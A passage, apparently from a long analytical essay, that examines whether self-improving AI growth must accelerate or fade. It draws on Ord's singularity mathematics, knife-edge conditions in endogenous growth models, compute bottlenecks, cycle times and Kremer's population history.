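Hanson's later post *Foom Debate, Again* likewise describes Yudkowsky's scenario as a sudden and lasting rise in the growth rate of the world economy's overall capacity. A jump from one steady exponential to a much faster one would fit that description too.

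Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could call the middle course unlikely when he thought no mathematics could predict the path of a takeoff. He replied that estimating the size of the gap an asteroid must pass through to hit the earth is a different problem from predicting its exact course. This is a fair answer if the size of the gap is known, but for p the size depends on how one measures capability, how long growth has to stay steady, and what one believed about p beforehand.

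### Acceleration without a singularity

When p is above one, the self-improvement equation always produces a singularity, so it gives the impression that growth either fades or becomes infinite. Ord checks this by replacing the power with an arbitrary function, dA/dt = f(A). At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

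T = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If f(A) is positive throughout and the integral is finite, A becomes infinite at time T. If the integral is infinite, A stays finite at every date, however fast it grows. For f(A) = kA^p with p above one, the integral gives T = 1/((p − 1)g₀).

For f(A) = A ln A, substituting u = ln A turns dA/(A ln A) into du/u, whose integral is ln u. The time to reach level A is therefore ln(ln A) plus a constant. This time rises very slowly but without limit as A increases, so A grows double exponentially but has no singularity, meaning it never becomes infinite in finite time. The table compares four functions, scaled so that A starts at 2.7 and initially grows 10% a year.

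| f(A) proportional to | Years until A reaches a million | Years until A reaches 10^100 | Years until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 128 | 2,293 | never |
| A ln A | 26 | 54 | never |
| A^1.1 | 72 | just under 100 | 100 |
| A (ln A)² | 9.3 | 9.96 | 10 |

A reaches a million 46 years earlier on the path with A ln A than on the path with A^1.1, although only the second path has a singularity. Whether a model has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to when it reaches a particular level of capability.

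A small change in the growth rate can turn acceleration without a singularity into acceleration with one. Multiplying A ln A by ln(ln A) gives triple exponential growth, still without a singularity, and the same holds when further nested logarithms are added as factors. Ord shows that raising the last factor in any such product to any power above one creates a singularity.

Growth is still not steady in Ord's example. When progress is proportional to A ln A, a 1% rise in A speeds up progress by (1 + 1/ln A)%. This percentage starts at 2, falls to 1.07 when A is a million, and approaches 1 without ever reaching it. Because it stays above 1, the growth rate keeps rising forever. The example shows that accelerating growth need not become infinite in finite time, but the claim that growth will not be steadily exponential still stands.

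The integral also depends on f at every level up to infinity. Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to A² until A reaches a million, and to A after that. Growth accelerates sharply through the first millionfold improvement and then becomes exponential, without a singularity. Ord concludes that no measurement over a finite range can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of f. A measured exponent above one still shows that growth is accelerating over that range.

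### What depends on the scale

An exponent is meaningful only if there is an agreed way to assign numbers to A. Computational efficiency has one, because a system that needs half the computation for the same result is twice as efficient. There is no agreed scale for intelligence, and Ord points out that even people who agreed on how to rank all AI systems could disagree about which numbers to give them.

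Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth, and it can also change whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. If A follows the self-improvement equation with p = 1.1, its proportional growth rate always rises, but that of ln A falls until A reaches about 22,000 and then rises. As an AI system improves from 100 to 10,000, a researcher measuring A could therefore correctly report that growth is speeding up, while another measuring ln A could correctly report that it is slowing down.

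Any path that keeps rising is exponential on some scale. With p = 2, a system that starts at A = 1 and initially grows at 100% a year becomes infinite after one year. If progress is measured by e^(1−1/A) instead of A, it grows steadily at 100% a year and reaches about 2.7 when A becomes infinite. This scale is contrived, but preferring another requires a reason. The premise that nothing favours p = 1 is therefore incomplete without a specified scale for measuring p.

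On every scale, systems overtake one another in the same order and first pass a particular test on the same date. If A has a singularity, so does ln A, because ln A becomes infinite whenever A does. Ord calls two measures similar when each grows without limit if the other does, and shows that if one of them has a singularity, the other has one at the same time. But one may grow exponentially while the other grows faster.

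A singularity in one measure of progress can be absent from another measure that has a maximum. Suppose an AI system succeeds at 90% of its tasks and improves by one percentage point a month. It fails once in 10 tasks at the start, once in 20 after five months and once in 100 after nine. After ten months it never fails, so the number of tasks per failure is infinite. That number follows the self-improvement equation with p = 2, while the success rate rises in a straight line to 100%. Ord compares this to the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which measure how long a task an AI can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on one kind of task, but such a system might still lack other abilities that people have.

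The scale matters less for a quantity that only passes the feedback on, such as capability in the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, better algorithms raise capability, which in turn improves algorithms. If the elasticities of these two steps are 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.4. Recording the square of capability doubles the first to 1.6 and halves the second to 0.25, which leaves the product unchanged. People who disagree about how to measure intelligence can therefore still agree on p, provided that the quantity that accumulates is algorithmic efficiency. But they would then be predicting the growth of efficiency, and what that growth means for intelligence would still depend on the scale.

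### How near to one is near enough

Growth looks exponential for a while even when p is only close to 1. A forecast therefore depends on how much probability lies close enough to 1, and it matters little that a smooth distribution over p gives exactly 1 a probability of zero.

Over N doublings of A, the growth rate stays within a factor of two of its starting value if p is within 1/N of one. The table shows how narrow this range is for different amounts of improvement, and how likely p is to fall inside it under two priors, one uniform from 0 to 2 and the other a bell curve centred on one with a standard deviation of 0.2.

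| Improvement in A | p must be within | Probability if p is anywhere from 0 to 2 | Probability under the bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 0.30 | 30% | 87% |
| Thousandfold | 0.10 | 10% | 38% |
| Millionfold | 0.05 | 5% | 20% |
| Billionfold | 0.03 | 3% | 13% |

Growth is thus fairly likely to stay roughly steady through a tenfold improvement under one set of beliefs, and very likely to under the other. It is unlikely to stay roughly steady through a billionfold improvement under either. The chance of hitting Yudkowsky's keyhole depends on how far ahead one looks and on how strongly other evidence already suggests a value near one.

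A factor of two in the growth rate is also a loose standard. If efficiency initially grows 2.5-fold a year, about the pace of recent progress in AI algorithms, a thousandfold improvement takes 7.5 years with p = 1, 5.4 years with p = 1.1, and 10.9 years with p = 0.9. An investor might accept an error of that size, but a government that needed safety rules in place before the thousandfold improvement arrived probably could not.

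If a mechanism produced p = 1 exactly, that value would deserve some probability of its own, as exact proportionality does for neutrons. For AI research on fixed hardware, where p = λ + φ, this would happen if AI researchers never duplicated one another's work (λ = 1) and every discovery added the same amount to efficiency (φ = 0). But a discovery that removes a tenth of the computation raises efficiency by a fixed percentage, whatever the current level. If such discoveries stayed equally easy to find, φ would be 1 and, without duplicated work, p would be 2. Duplicated work and harder discoveries would lower p, but there is no obvious reason why they would lower it by exactly 1. The premise that nothing favours p = 1 therefore seems reasonable for software efficiency, though it rests on the absence of a known mechanism.

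### The same argument in both directions

The argument gives no reason to expect acceleration rather than slowdown. The bell curve in the table gives each a probability of one half only because it is centred at one. Separate beliefs about λ and φ can give quite different odds. If the two are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, p exceeds one with a probability of 50%. If the range for φ is instead −1 to 1, the probability falls to 25%, and if it is −2 to 1, to 17%. These differences come entirely from the range chosen for φ, which needs its own evidence.

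Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI to stall at first and speed up later. He gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run. A compiler that optimises itself gets faster only once, perhaps by 50%. EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to them and then stalled. Yudkowsky thought a young AI would also stall unless its programmers kept improving it, and that it would take off only once its improvements were large enough to lead to others. He based this prediction on his views about intelligence and brain evolution, and it gets no further support from the fact that steady exponential growth requires a narrow range of conditions.

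His two alternatives, flatlining and blowing up, also leave out growth that slows without stopping. The path with p = 0.9, for example, still brings a thousandfold improvement in eleven years. Even if p is below one, AI progress need not stall, and people may still be unable to keep pace with it.

An exponent below one also doesn't guarantee a slowdown while outside inputs are growing. If p is 0.9 and computing power is as assumed at the beginning of this section, an AI whose efficiency is growing 20% a year would see that growth rate rise towards 50% a year.

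## Mechanisms that might hold growth steady

The forecast that self-improvement must speed up or slow down depends on the assumption that nothing makes an exponent of one more likely than nearby values. Economists have spent decades looking for a mechanism that would. Growiec showed that steady exponential growth always needs some exact condition, so no mechanism can remove every such condition from a model where everything may vary. But a mechanism can replace a condition that would hold only by coincidence, such as one on the productivity of research, with one that there is good reason to expect. The proposed mechanisms differ greatly in how well they do this.

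### More researchers, more products

In Romer's model, a larger research workforce makes growth permanently faster, which is hard to reconcile with twentieth-century growth. Young (1998) proposed in *Growth without Scale Effects* that the extra researchers work on extra products. He took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, who studied inventions in shipping in the 1930s and noticed that inventors often meet the same need in many ways. Gilfillan found 20 ways of guiding a piston rod in one book and 18 methods of contraception in another. A bigger market can support more of these parallel solutions. If each needs its own researchers to keep improving, total research rises with the population while each product improves no faster than before.

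In Young's model, a firm pays for research before it can sell anything, and the cost rises steeply with the size of the improvement. The firm raises quality until a further 1% would add the same percentage to its research cost as to its sales. Suppose 1% more quality always raises sales by 3%, and raises the research cost by 2.5% times the ratio of new quality to old. The two percentages are equal when that ratio is 1.2, so every firm improves its product by 20% per period. This rate does not depend on population size. If the population doubles, so does the number of firms that can cover their costs.

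This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that a 20% improvement takes the same research effort however good the product already is, which is Romer's φ = 1 applied to each product. The second is that customers respond to quality in the same way however many rival products there are. If more rivals made them less responsive, a larger population would slow growth. Young called the complete absence of a population effect on growth "a knife-edge case", though he did not think it extreme, since the true effect could lie on either side of zero.

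In a draft of *Growth: With or Without Scale Effects?*, Jones (1998) expressed the assumption about variety as an exponent, ν, so that a population of L has L^ν products. If a fixed share of people do research, the number of researchers per product is proportional to L^(1−ν), and with φ = 1 the growth rate of each product's productivity is proportional to that number. That rate is constant only if ν is exactly one. With population growth of 1% a year and ν = 0.9, productivity growth that starts at 2% reaches 2.2% after a century and doubles after about 700 years. With ν = 0.5, it reaches 3.3% after a century. If ν is above one, the number of researchers per product keeps falling, and the growth rate of each product's productivity falls toward zero.

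The case for a variety exponent of ν = 1 is stronger than the case for φ = 1. If every product needs the same number of customers to pay for its development, a country with twice the people can support twice the products. This holds only if inventing the thousandth product is as hard as inventing the tenth. Jones notes that if existing products affect the invention of new ones with an exponent γ, then ν = 1/(1 − γ). This equals one only when γ is zero, meaning that existing products neither help nor hinder the invention of new ones. A γ of 0.1 gives ν ≈ 1.11.

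### What the tests of product variety found

Peretto, Howitt and others published related models at about the same time. Economists call them Schumpeterian, after Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as new products driving out old ones. In these models, productivity keeps growing if research keeps pace with the economy, so spending a constant share of national income on research is enough. Jones's semi-endogenous model instead requires the amount of research to keep growing.

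Ha and Howitt (2007), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, compared the two predictions using American data. From the early 1950s, the growth rate of the research workforce fell by more than two-thirds, but productivity growth did not fall with it. Research spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP from 1957 to 2000, as the Schumpeterian models require.

Ha and Howitt also tested for cointegration, a stable long-run relation between two drifting series. Semi-endogenous theory implies such a relation between productivity and research input, while Schumpeterian theory implies one between GDP and research spending, with the two rising in equal proportion. They found strong evidence of the Schumpeterian relation and none of the semi-endogenous one. The semi-endogenous equation also did worse at forecasting, because it kept predicting a slowdown that had not arrived by 2000.

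Madsen (2008), in *Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, compared the two kinds of model using international data. Saunoris (2011), in *An empirical note on R & D growth models with regional implications*, re-examined both using US data from 1960 to 2007 and found support for the Schumpeterian models.

Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed this literature and agreed that most of it favours product variety, but found at least one serious flaw in every study. Some treated patent counts as a measure of knowledge. Others filled gaps in the research data by interpolation, or ran regressions on trending series, which can appear related when they are not. Herzer's own tests used productivity figures and actual counts of researchers for the United States and 19 other rich countries from 1980 to 2014, and the results strongly favoured the semi-endogenous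 model.

The dispute matters for estimating how far φ is from one, but neither side's tests could show that φ is exactly one. A φ of 0.95 would slow growth too gradually to detect in fifty years of data.

### Peretto's wider range of parameters

Peretto later claimed to have removed the exact condition. *Robust endogenous growth* (Peretto, 2018) describes a model in which total production can rise more than proportionally with firms' knowledge and growth is still steady, for what he calls a "thick set of parameter values". *Super-robust endogenous growth* (Massari and Peretto, 2026) extends this to production that rises less than proportionally. In both models, the entry of new firms keeps growth steady. When knowledge makes firms more profitable, more firms enter, each gets a smaller share of the market, and the return a single firm earns on its research becomes constant again.

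A simplified example shows how the entry of new firms can hold growth steady. Let Z be the knowledge of a typical firm, and suppose total sales are proportional to Z². If the number of firms were fixed and each spent a tenth of its sales on research, Z would grow at a rate proportional to Z² and become infinite at a finite date. Suppose instead that firms enter until sales per firm just cover running costs, which are proportional to Z. Sales and research spending per firm are then also proportional to Z, so Z grows exponentially, and the number of firms rises in proportion to Z. If total sales were proportional to Z³, the number of firms would rise in proportion to Z², and knowledge would still grow exponentially.

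Growth in this example stays steady whatever the exponent on sales, which is an improvement over Romer's model, but only if running costs rise exactly in proportion to knowledge, Z. If they rise as Z^0.9, research spending per firm also rises as Z^0.9 and growth slows. The model replaces an exact condition on the returns to knowledge with one on the cost of staying in business, and a defender of the model would have to explain why that condition holds.

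Massari and Peretto also derive a test of their version. When returns for the whole economy are increasing, an economy far from its steady growth rate should return to it at a slower rate than one close to it, and when they are decreasing it should return at a faster rate. They estimate this on a panel of countries since the Industrial Revolution and find increasing returns, which would mean that entry has been preventing explosive growth.

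The economist Philip Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, accepts that these two models avoid the knife-edge but thinks they make another problem worse. If a constant number of researchers per product gives exponential growth, then moving the same researchers onto fewer and fewer products makes growth faster than exponential. Almost every model of this family therefore implies that an economy could produce unlimited output in very little time by shrinking its range of products fast enough. This would require researchers to switch products instantly, but the gains would be enormous even with some friction. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that permanently cutting variety to early modern levels would be equivalent to a roughly hundredfold rise in living standards. A country, or even a large firm, could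 have tried this at any time, and it is hard to believe that nobody noticed the opportunity.

Young's original model avoids the objection because adding researchers to a single product achieves very little. Trammell describes progress on a product as rising with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers working on it. But a model with such weak returns to extra researchers largely assumes the result that product variety was supposed to explain.

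### Is the knife-edge an artefact of convenient functions?

Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, also dispute the criticism. They argue that the knife-edge comes from economists' habit of writing research as a power of A because powers are easy to work with. In their more general version, the number of researchers is fixed and dA/dt can be any function of A. Growth continues forever at a positive rate if the ratio of dA/dt to A approaches a positive constant as A becomes large. The growth rate may fall, rise or do both as it approaches that constant.

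A simple equation of this type is

dA/dt = aA + bA^θ

with a and b positive and θ below one. Dividing by A gives g = a + bA^(θ−1). As A rises, the second term shrinks towards zero and the growth rate settles at a. This happens for every positive a and b and every θ below one, so none of these three numbers has to take an exact value.

But the first term contains a fourth number, the exponent on A, which the equation sets to one. The table shows the growth rate when that exponent differs slightly from one, with a = 0.02, b = 0.08 and θ = 0.5.

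| Level of A | First exponent 0.9 | First exponent 1 | First exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.1% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 2.0% | 8.0% |

Adding a second term makes the early path more flexible. The larger exponent still determines long-run growth, which is steady only if that exponent is one.

Dalgaard and Kreiner's example avoids an explicit exponent. They treat existing ideas and researchers as two inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the elasticity is above one, growth settles at a positive rate even with a constant population, but if it is below one, long-run growth requires a growing population. They argue that the same criticism applies to the usual semi-endogenous model, which multiplies powers of A and L, because it assumes an elasticity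 of exactly one and there is no particular reason to believe in that value either.

This is a fair point about the standard equation, but the example also requires that doubling both ideas and researchers exactly doubles the number of discoveries. If discoveries slightly less than doubled, growth with a constant population would fade. The case with an elasticity above one also implies, oddly, that new ideas would keep appearing with no researchers, because dA/dt would still be proportional to A.

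Dalgaard and Kreiner ask why a new piece of information should ever become completely useless for finding others just because many others already exist. For growth to stay steady, though, the usefulness of new ideas has to stop falling, and intuition is little guide to whether it does. If dA/dt is proportional to A^0.9, one more idea when A is a million helps about a quarter as much as it did when A was one, and its usefulness reaches zero only in the limit. Yet the growth rate of A keeps falling.

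They also exclude explosive growth at the outset, so their result explains only how growth might avoid fading, given that something else keeps it from accelerating.

### The best of many draws

Another approach derives the exponent from the supply of ideas. In a 1997 article, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Samuel Kortum modelled research as a series of random draws of techniques that vary in quality. Only the best technique found so far is worth using. How fast it improves depends on the upper tail of the quality distribution, meaning how common very good techniques are.

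Suppose the chance that a draw is better than z is z^(−κ), which is called a Pareto distribution. After M draws, the best is roughly the value at which one draw in M does better, so M × A^(−κ) = 1 and

A = M^(1/κ)

With κ = 2, it takes four times as many draws to double A. If a fixed number of researchers makes R draws a year, then dM/dt = R, and differentiating gives

dA/dt = (R/κ) A^(1−κ)

This is the idea production function with φ = 1 − κ. Since κ must be positive, φ is always below one, which rules out Romer's case of φ = 1. Steady growth therefore needs an exponentially growing number of draws, as in Jones's semi-endogenous theory.

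The model also explains why patents per person had not risen for fifty years despite a bigger market and better training, which puzzled Gilfillan. The chance that the next draw beats all M earlier ones is 1/M, so if the number of draws grows 4% a year, new records appear at a constant average rate even though more and more people are looking. If the distribution has a Pareto tail, records also beat their predecessors by the same typical percentage, whatever the level already reached. With κ = 2, half of them are better by more than 41%. Growth is steady because both the rate of improvements and their typical percentage size stay constant.

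Other tails do not produce steady growth. If quality follows an exponential distribution, in which the chance of beating z is e^(−z), the best of M draws is about ln M. If the number of draws grows 4% a year, A then rises by the same amount every year, so its growth rate falls towards zero. With a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the best draw grows as the square root of time, so the growth rate halves whenever the elapsed time quadruples. Kortum's model gives steady growth for any κ, but only if the tail continues to follow a power law, at least approximately, however high quality rises.

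*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) removes this restriction. In its model, researchers discover ingredients and combine them into recipes. Each of N ingredients can be in a recipe or not, so there are 2^N possible recipes. If quality has an exponential tail, the best recipe has a quality of about ln(2^N), or 0.69N, so technology, A, grows at the same rate as the number of ingredients. The tail no longer has to follow a power law, and its exact thinness matters little. If the chance of beating z is e^(−z^b) for some positive b, technology grows at 1/b times the growth rate of the number of ingredients.

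The exact condition now applies to the number of ingredients, which must grow exponentially. In Jones's model it does so because the research population grows exponentially, so the linear equation is again the one for population. Somebody must also find the best recipe, and a hundred ingredients give more than 10^30 to search. Dalgaard and Kreiner mention an earlier theory by Martin Weitzman in which the number of possible ideas also rises combinatorially, but growth may eventually settle at a constant rate because people can process only a limited number of them.

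Once technology supplies its own researchers, each model gives steady growth only at a single parameter value. If the number of draws per year is proportional to A, Kortum's equation becomes dA/dt = cA^(2−κ), so p is one only if κ is exactly one. In the recipe model, suppose each researcher finds ingredients at a constant rate and the number of researchers is proportional to A. The number of ingredients, N, then grows at a rate proportional to N^(1/b), which is linear only if b is exactly one. At other values of κ and b, growth accelerates or slows, even for distributions that gave steady growth with an outside supply of researchers.

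### Scarce inputs

Growth might also stay steady because a slow-growing input limits it. The number of AI systems may grow quickly while the supply of chips that run their experiments does not. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as a combination of labour and computing power, with a constant elasticity of substitution between them. They hold the supply of chips fixed and ask under what conditions an explosion would follow once AI systems can do all the labour.

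Whether growth explodes depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. If it is above one, plentiful labour can make up for scarce computing, and an explosion requires λ + φ > 1, as it would with no bottleneck. If it is exactly one, research behaves as it does under partial automation, and λ counts only in proportion to labour's share. If it is below one, no amount of labour can raise research effort above a ceiling, and an explosion requires φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion on their own. Their estimates of the elasticity were above or below one depending on how they measured computing power.

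If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the biggest models, the number of experiments a company can run is its research computing divided by what one large training run uses. Better algorithms do not raise this number, because they increase the effective computing in both amounts by the same factor. Larger models increase the computing each experiment needs.

The table shows a case with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, λ = 0.8 and φ = 0.7. The supply of chips is fixed, AI labour is proportional to A, and growth starts at 10% a year.

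| AI labour | Research effort | p at that point | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 9.9% |
| 9 | 1.8 | 0.78 | 8.3% |
| 99 | 1.98 | 0.71 | 4.4% |

Effort can never exceed 2. The exponent p starts above one and falls towards φ as chips become the limiting factor. It passes through one when labour has risen by two thirds, and the growth rate peaks there at about 10.3%. Growth looks fairly steady through the first ninefold improvement, but the bottleneck keeps lowering p rather than holding it at one.

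If the supply of chips grows exponentially, growth settles at a steady rate, as it does in Jones's semi-endogenous model when the research workforce grows. Steady growth then depends on the chip industry's output growing exactly exponentially. If better AI also helps to build chips, the chip supply is part of the feedback loop and can't serve as an outside factor that keeps growth steady.

Human labour can also be the scarce input, and Aghion and colleagues showed that automation can then produce steady growth. In their model, tasks are hard to substitute for one another, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. If the fraction is 1% and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output eventually grows 2% a year. As people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, the bottleneck eases at a constant rate. The equation for automation has to be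 linear in this model, because the yearly fall in human tasks must be exactly proportional to the number left, and nothing in the nature of tasks suggests that it should be.

In Tadepalli's model of AI research, the pace of automation depends on the technology. Each 1% rise in A shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ percent. Suppose again that the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and that people divide their time evenly among the tasks left to them. Halving the human share then quadruples the ceiling on research effort, so when AI labour is plentiful, effort rises as A^(2μ) and

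p = φ + 2λμ

With λ = 0.8 and φ = 0.7, growth is steady only if μ is 0.1875. Growth accelerates if μ is higher, provided AI labour stays plentiful, and slows if μ is lower. If a bottleneck recedes as technology improves, steady growth therefore still depends on exact parameter values, and there is one more parameter to consider.

### How long one cycle takes

Ord considers a different kind of limit, the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once, and calls it the generation time. Someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute to the next improvement. A differential equation leaves out this delay because it treats feedback as instantaneous.

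Let Aₙ be the level of technology after n cycles and Tₙ the length of the nth cycle. Ord proves that A has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold together:

- the cycle lengths T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total
- the gains from the cycles add up to infinity

If the cycle lengths add up to a finite total, infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time, and A becomes infinite unless the gains shrink so fast that they also add up to a finite amount. If the total is infinite, only finitely many cycles fit before any date, so A stays finite, as in any model that changes once a year.

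Shrinking cycles add up to a finite time only if they shrink fast enough, as they do when each is half as long as the last. Cycles of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. The first million take just over 14 years, and each further millionfold increase in their number adds about another 14.

Neither condition can compensate for a failure of the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In one, cycle n takes 1/n years and multiplies the technology level A by 2^A. Starting from A = 1, A reaches about 10^620 in four cycles, or roughly two years, but never becomes infinite. In the other, cycle n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A is about 3 after two years and about 70 after fifty, yet it becomes infinite a little after year 100.

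The doubling time of A can't replace the generation time in this test. For example, if each monthly cycle squares A, so that it goes from 10 to 100 to 10,000, the doubling time halves every month and approaches zero, but the cycle still takes a month, so there is no singularity.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. In AI research, a loop can take seconds if it rewrites the software around a model, months if it improves the training process, and decades if it develops a new way of making chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system and probably run out of improvements if the slower parts stay the same. If some loop that matters can never take less than a week, the model has no singularity, whatever happens to A in each cycle.

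A minimum generation time rules out the original forecast of infinite growth in finite time, but growth could still accelerate. Once cycles reach that minimum, the growth rate depends on the gain per cycle. Ord finds it plausible that each cycle improves the level of technology, A, by a fixed proportion, which would make growth exponential. For example, if cycles take a month and each adds 10%, technology triples every year.

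A floor on the generation time keeps growth exponential only if each cycle improves technology by a fixed proportion. If the gain per cycle is kA^q, where A is the level of technology, q must be exactly one, the same condition that applies when technology improves once a year. The floor does not determine q. The percentage gain per cycle shrinks as A rises if q is below one and increases if q is above one, in which case growth accelerates without limit but never reaches a singularity. Such growth, faster than exponential but always finite, required an unusual function in the continuous model, but here any q above one produces it.

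### A cap on the growth rate

A physical cap on the growth rate itself works differently. Suppose that feedback alone would make technology grow at the rate kA^(p−1), but some process prevents it from growing by more than G a year. One smooth way to write this is

g = kA^(p−1) / (1 + kA^(p−1)/G)

When A is small, the denominator is close to one, so technology follows the usual self-improvement equation. When A is large and p is above one, the growth rate approaches the cap, G. The table uses a G of 100% a year and a k of 10%.

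| Level of A | p = 1.4 | p = 1.5 | p = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 39% | 50% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 91% | 96% |
| 1 million | 96% | 99% | 99.7% |

Growth becomes steady for every p above one, and no exponent needs an exact value. The strength of the feedback affects only how soon the cap takes over. Growiec's theorem still requires an exact condition, which here is that G does not depend on A. If G rose as A^0.05, growth would keep accelerating. The cap may come from a process that better technology cannot speed up. In that case G is constant because A has no effect on it, and there is no need to assume that two opposing effects happen to cancel.

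A cap on the percentage growth rate is harder to identify. Many physical limits, such as the number of chips that existing factories can make in a year, apply to absolute speed, and a cap on dA/dt gives linear growth. A minimum generation time caps the number of cycles per year, but this limits the growth rate only if the percentage gain per cycle is also capped. Copying does limit percentage growth. If a machine needs at least a year to build another like itself, the number of machines can at most double each year, however many there already are. For ideas, Trammell suggests there may be a fastest rate at which anyone can improve the production of a given good, since perhaps no research team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes.

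Even a firm cap would not justify forecasting that growth will continue at its present pace. In the table, growth rises about elevenfold before it levels off, and only a cap close to the current rate would prevent that rise.

The cap also has to apply to the right quantity, because economic growth can accelerate even when the efficiency of producing each good grows at a steady rate. In Trammell's example, efficiency can improve only at a fixed maximum rate, but robots build more robots. If efficiency stayed constant, the number of robots would grow exponentially. Because efficiency rises exponentially, so does the rate at which robots copy themselves, and output grows double exponentially.

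## Changes of regime: growth that is exponential only for a time

One can also answer the knife-edge argument by accepting that nothing holds p at one but dropping the premise that p is constant over the range that matters. A long record of exponential growth may then be one stage in a history that also includes acceleration and slowdown. This answer doesn't require p to be set to an exact value, because an exponent that falls gradually from above one to below one must pass through one.

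Growth looks steady while p is crossing one. Suppose p starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.1 with every tenfold improvement in A. The growth rate rises by 12% during the first tenfold improvement, is back at its starting value after a hundredfold improvement, and is 29% below it after a thousandfold one. If p had stayed at 1.1, the thousandfold improvement would have doubled the growth rate. A drifting exponent can therefore keep growth steady for longer than a constant exponent that is initially just as close to one.

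The exponent can change because research gradually gets harder or easier, or because a bottleneck appears or disappears, as when a fixed supply of chips begins to limit AI research. A new technology can also replace the process that used to drive growth, as farming replaced hunting. A gradual change affects the growth rate as it happens, but a new process can grow for a long time inside the old economy before it affects total output.

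### Population growth before the 1960s

The longest record of growth with p above one is that of the human population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained it with two assumptions. Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, N. And population rises until income per person is back at a fixed level, so better technology leads to more people and not to richer ones. Together they imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself:

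dN/dt = cN²

This is the self-improvement equation with an exponent of two. The table gives some of the estimates that Kremer compiled.

| Year | World population | Growth per year over the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% |
| 1750 | 720 million | 0.45% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
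| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

Kremer estimated the power of population to which its growth rate is proportional. His main estimate was 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08. Other versions gave 0.91 to 1.43, so p for population was between about 1.9 and 2.4. The early population figures are very uncertain, but random errors in them would tend to hide the pattern, because an estimate that is too low makes the population look smaller, and its later growth faster, than they really were.

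The exponent p is higher for technology. If landowners receive a third of output, population in this model rises as the cube of technology. The growth rate of technology therefore also rises as the cube of technology's level, so p is four.

A rising growth rate could have had some other cause that strengthened over time, so Kremer tested the role of population with a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas from melting ice cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500, the regions' levels of technology followed the order of their land area exactly, and the last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. A random ranking of five regions would match that order once in 120 times. The model's numerical predictions are less accurate. When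 Kremer fitted it to the Old World's population density, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, where the estimate is 0.36.

### The demographic transition

In 1960 the engineers von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted an equation of this kind to two thousand years of population figures. It gave an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that Kremer presumes was a joke. Population growth peaked in the 1960s at about 2% a year and has since fallen to about 1%, so the equation stopped fitting the data soon after it was published.

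In Kremer's full model, population can't grow arbitrarily fast, but the growth rate of technology keeps rising as long as population does. Eventually technology improves too fast for population growth to absorb the gains, and income per person begins to rise. Beyond a certain income, parents have fewer children, so population growth slows. The acceleration therefore ends without any outside event or change in how research works.

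Kremer estimated the effort exponent λ at 1.2 and the spillover exponent φ at 0.4. While each 1% improvement in technology raised population by 3%, the exponent p was 0.4 + 1.2 × 3, or 4. Once better technology stopped raising population, p fell to φ alone, or 0.4. From then on, steady growth needs a growing population, as in Jones's semi-endogenous model. If population grows 1% a year, technology grows 2% a year.

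These figures assume that modern growth is already on its steady path, which Jones doubts. They also put λ above one, whereas Jones expects it to be below one. The drop in p is still large under other plausible values because it comes mainly from losing the link between technology and population.

Kremer considered a rival explanation in which population never mattered and φ recently fell from about four to below one. The historical series can't rule this out. Kremer thought it less plausible, partly because it implies that each discovery now helps the next one less than before, just when science has become more systematic.

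Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes the same reversal. For most of history, better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep led to more people, but in the last century women have had fewer children and living standards have risen. It adds that a larger economy still has more capacity to innovate. The transition cut the link from output to population, but a rich society can also turn output into research by paying for laboratories and machines. If the link from output to research became strong enough, p could rise again.

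### Hanson's growth modes

Kremer's equation describes a smooth acceleration. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, or modes, with rapid transitions between them. It uses estimates of world output going back to two million BC, and Hanson's preferred version has three modes.

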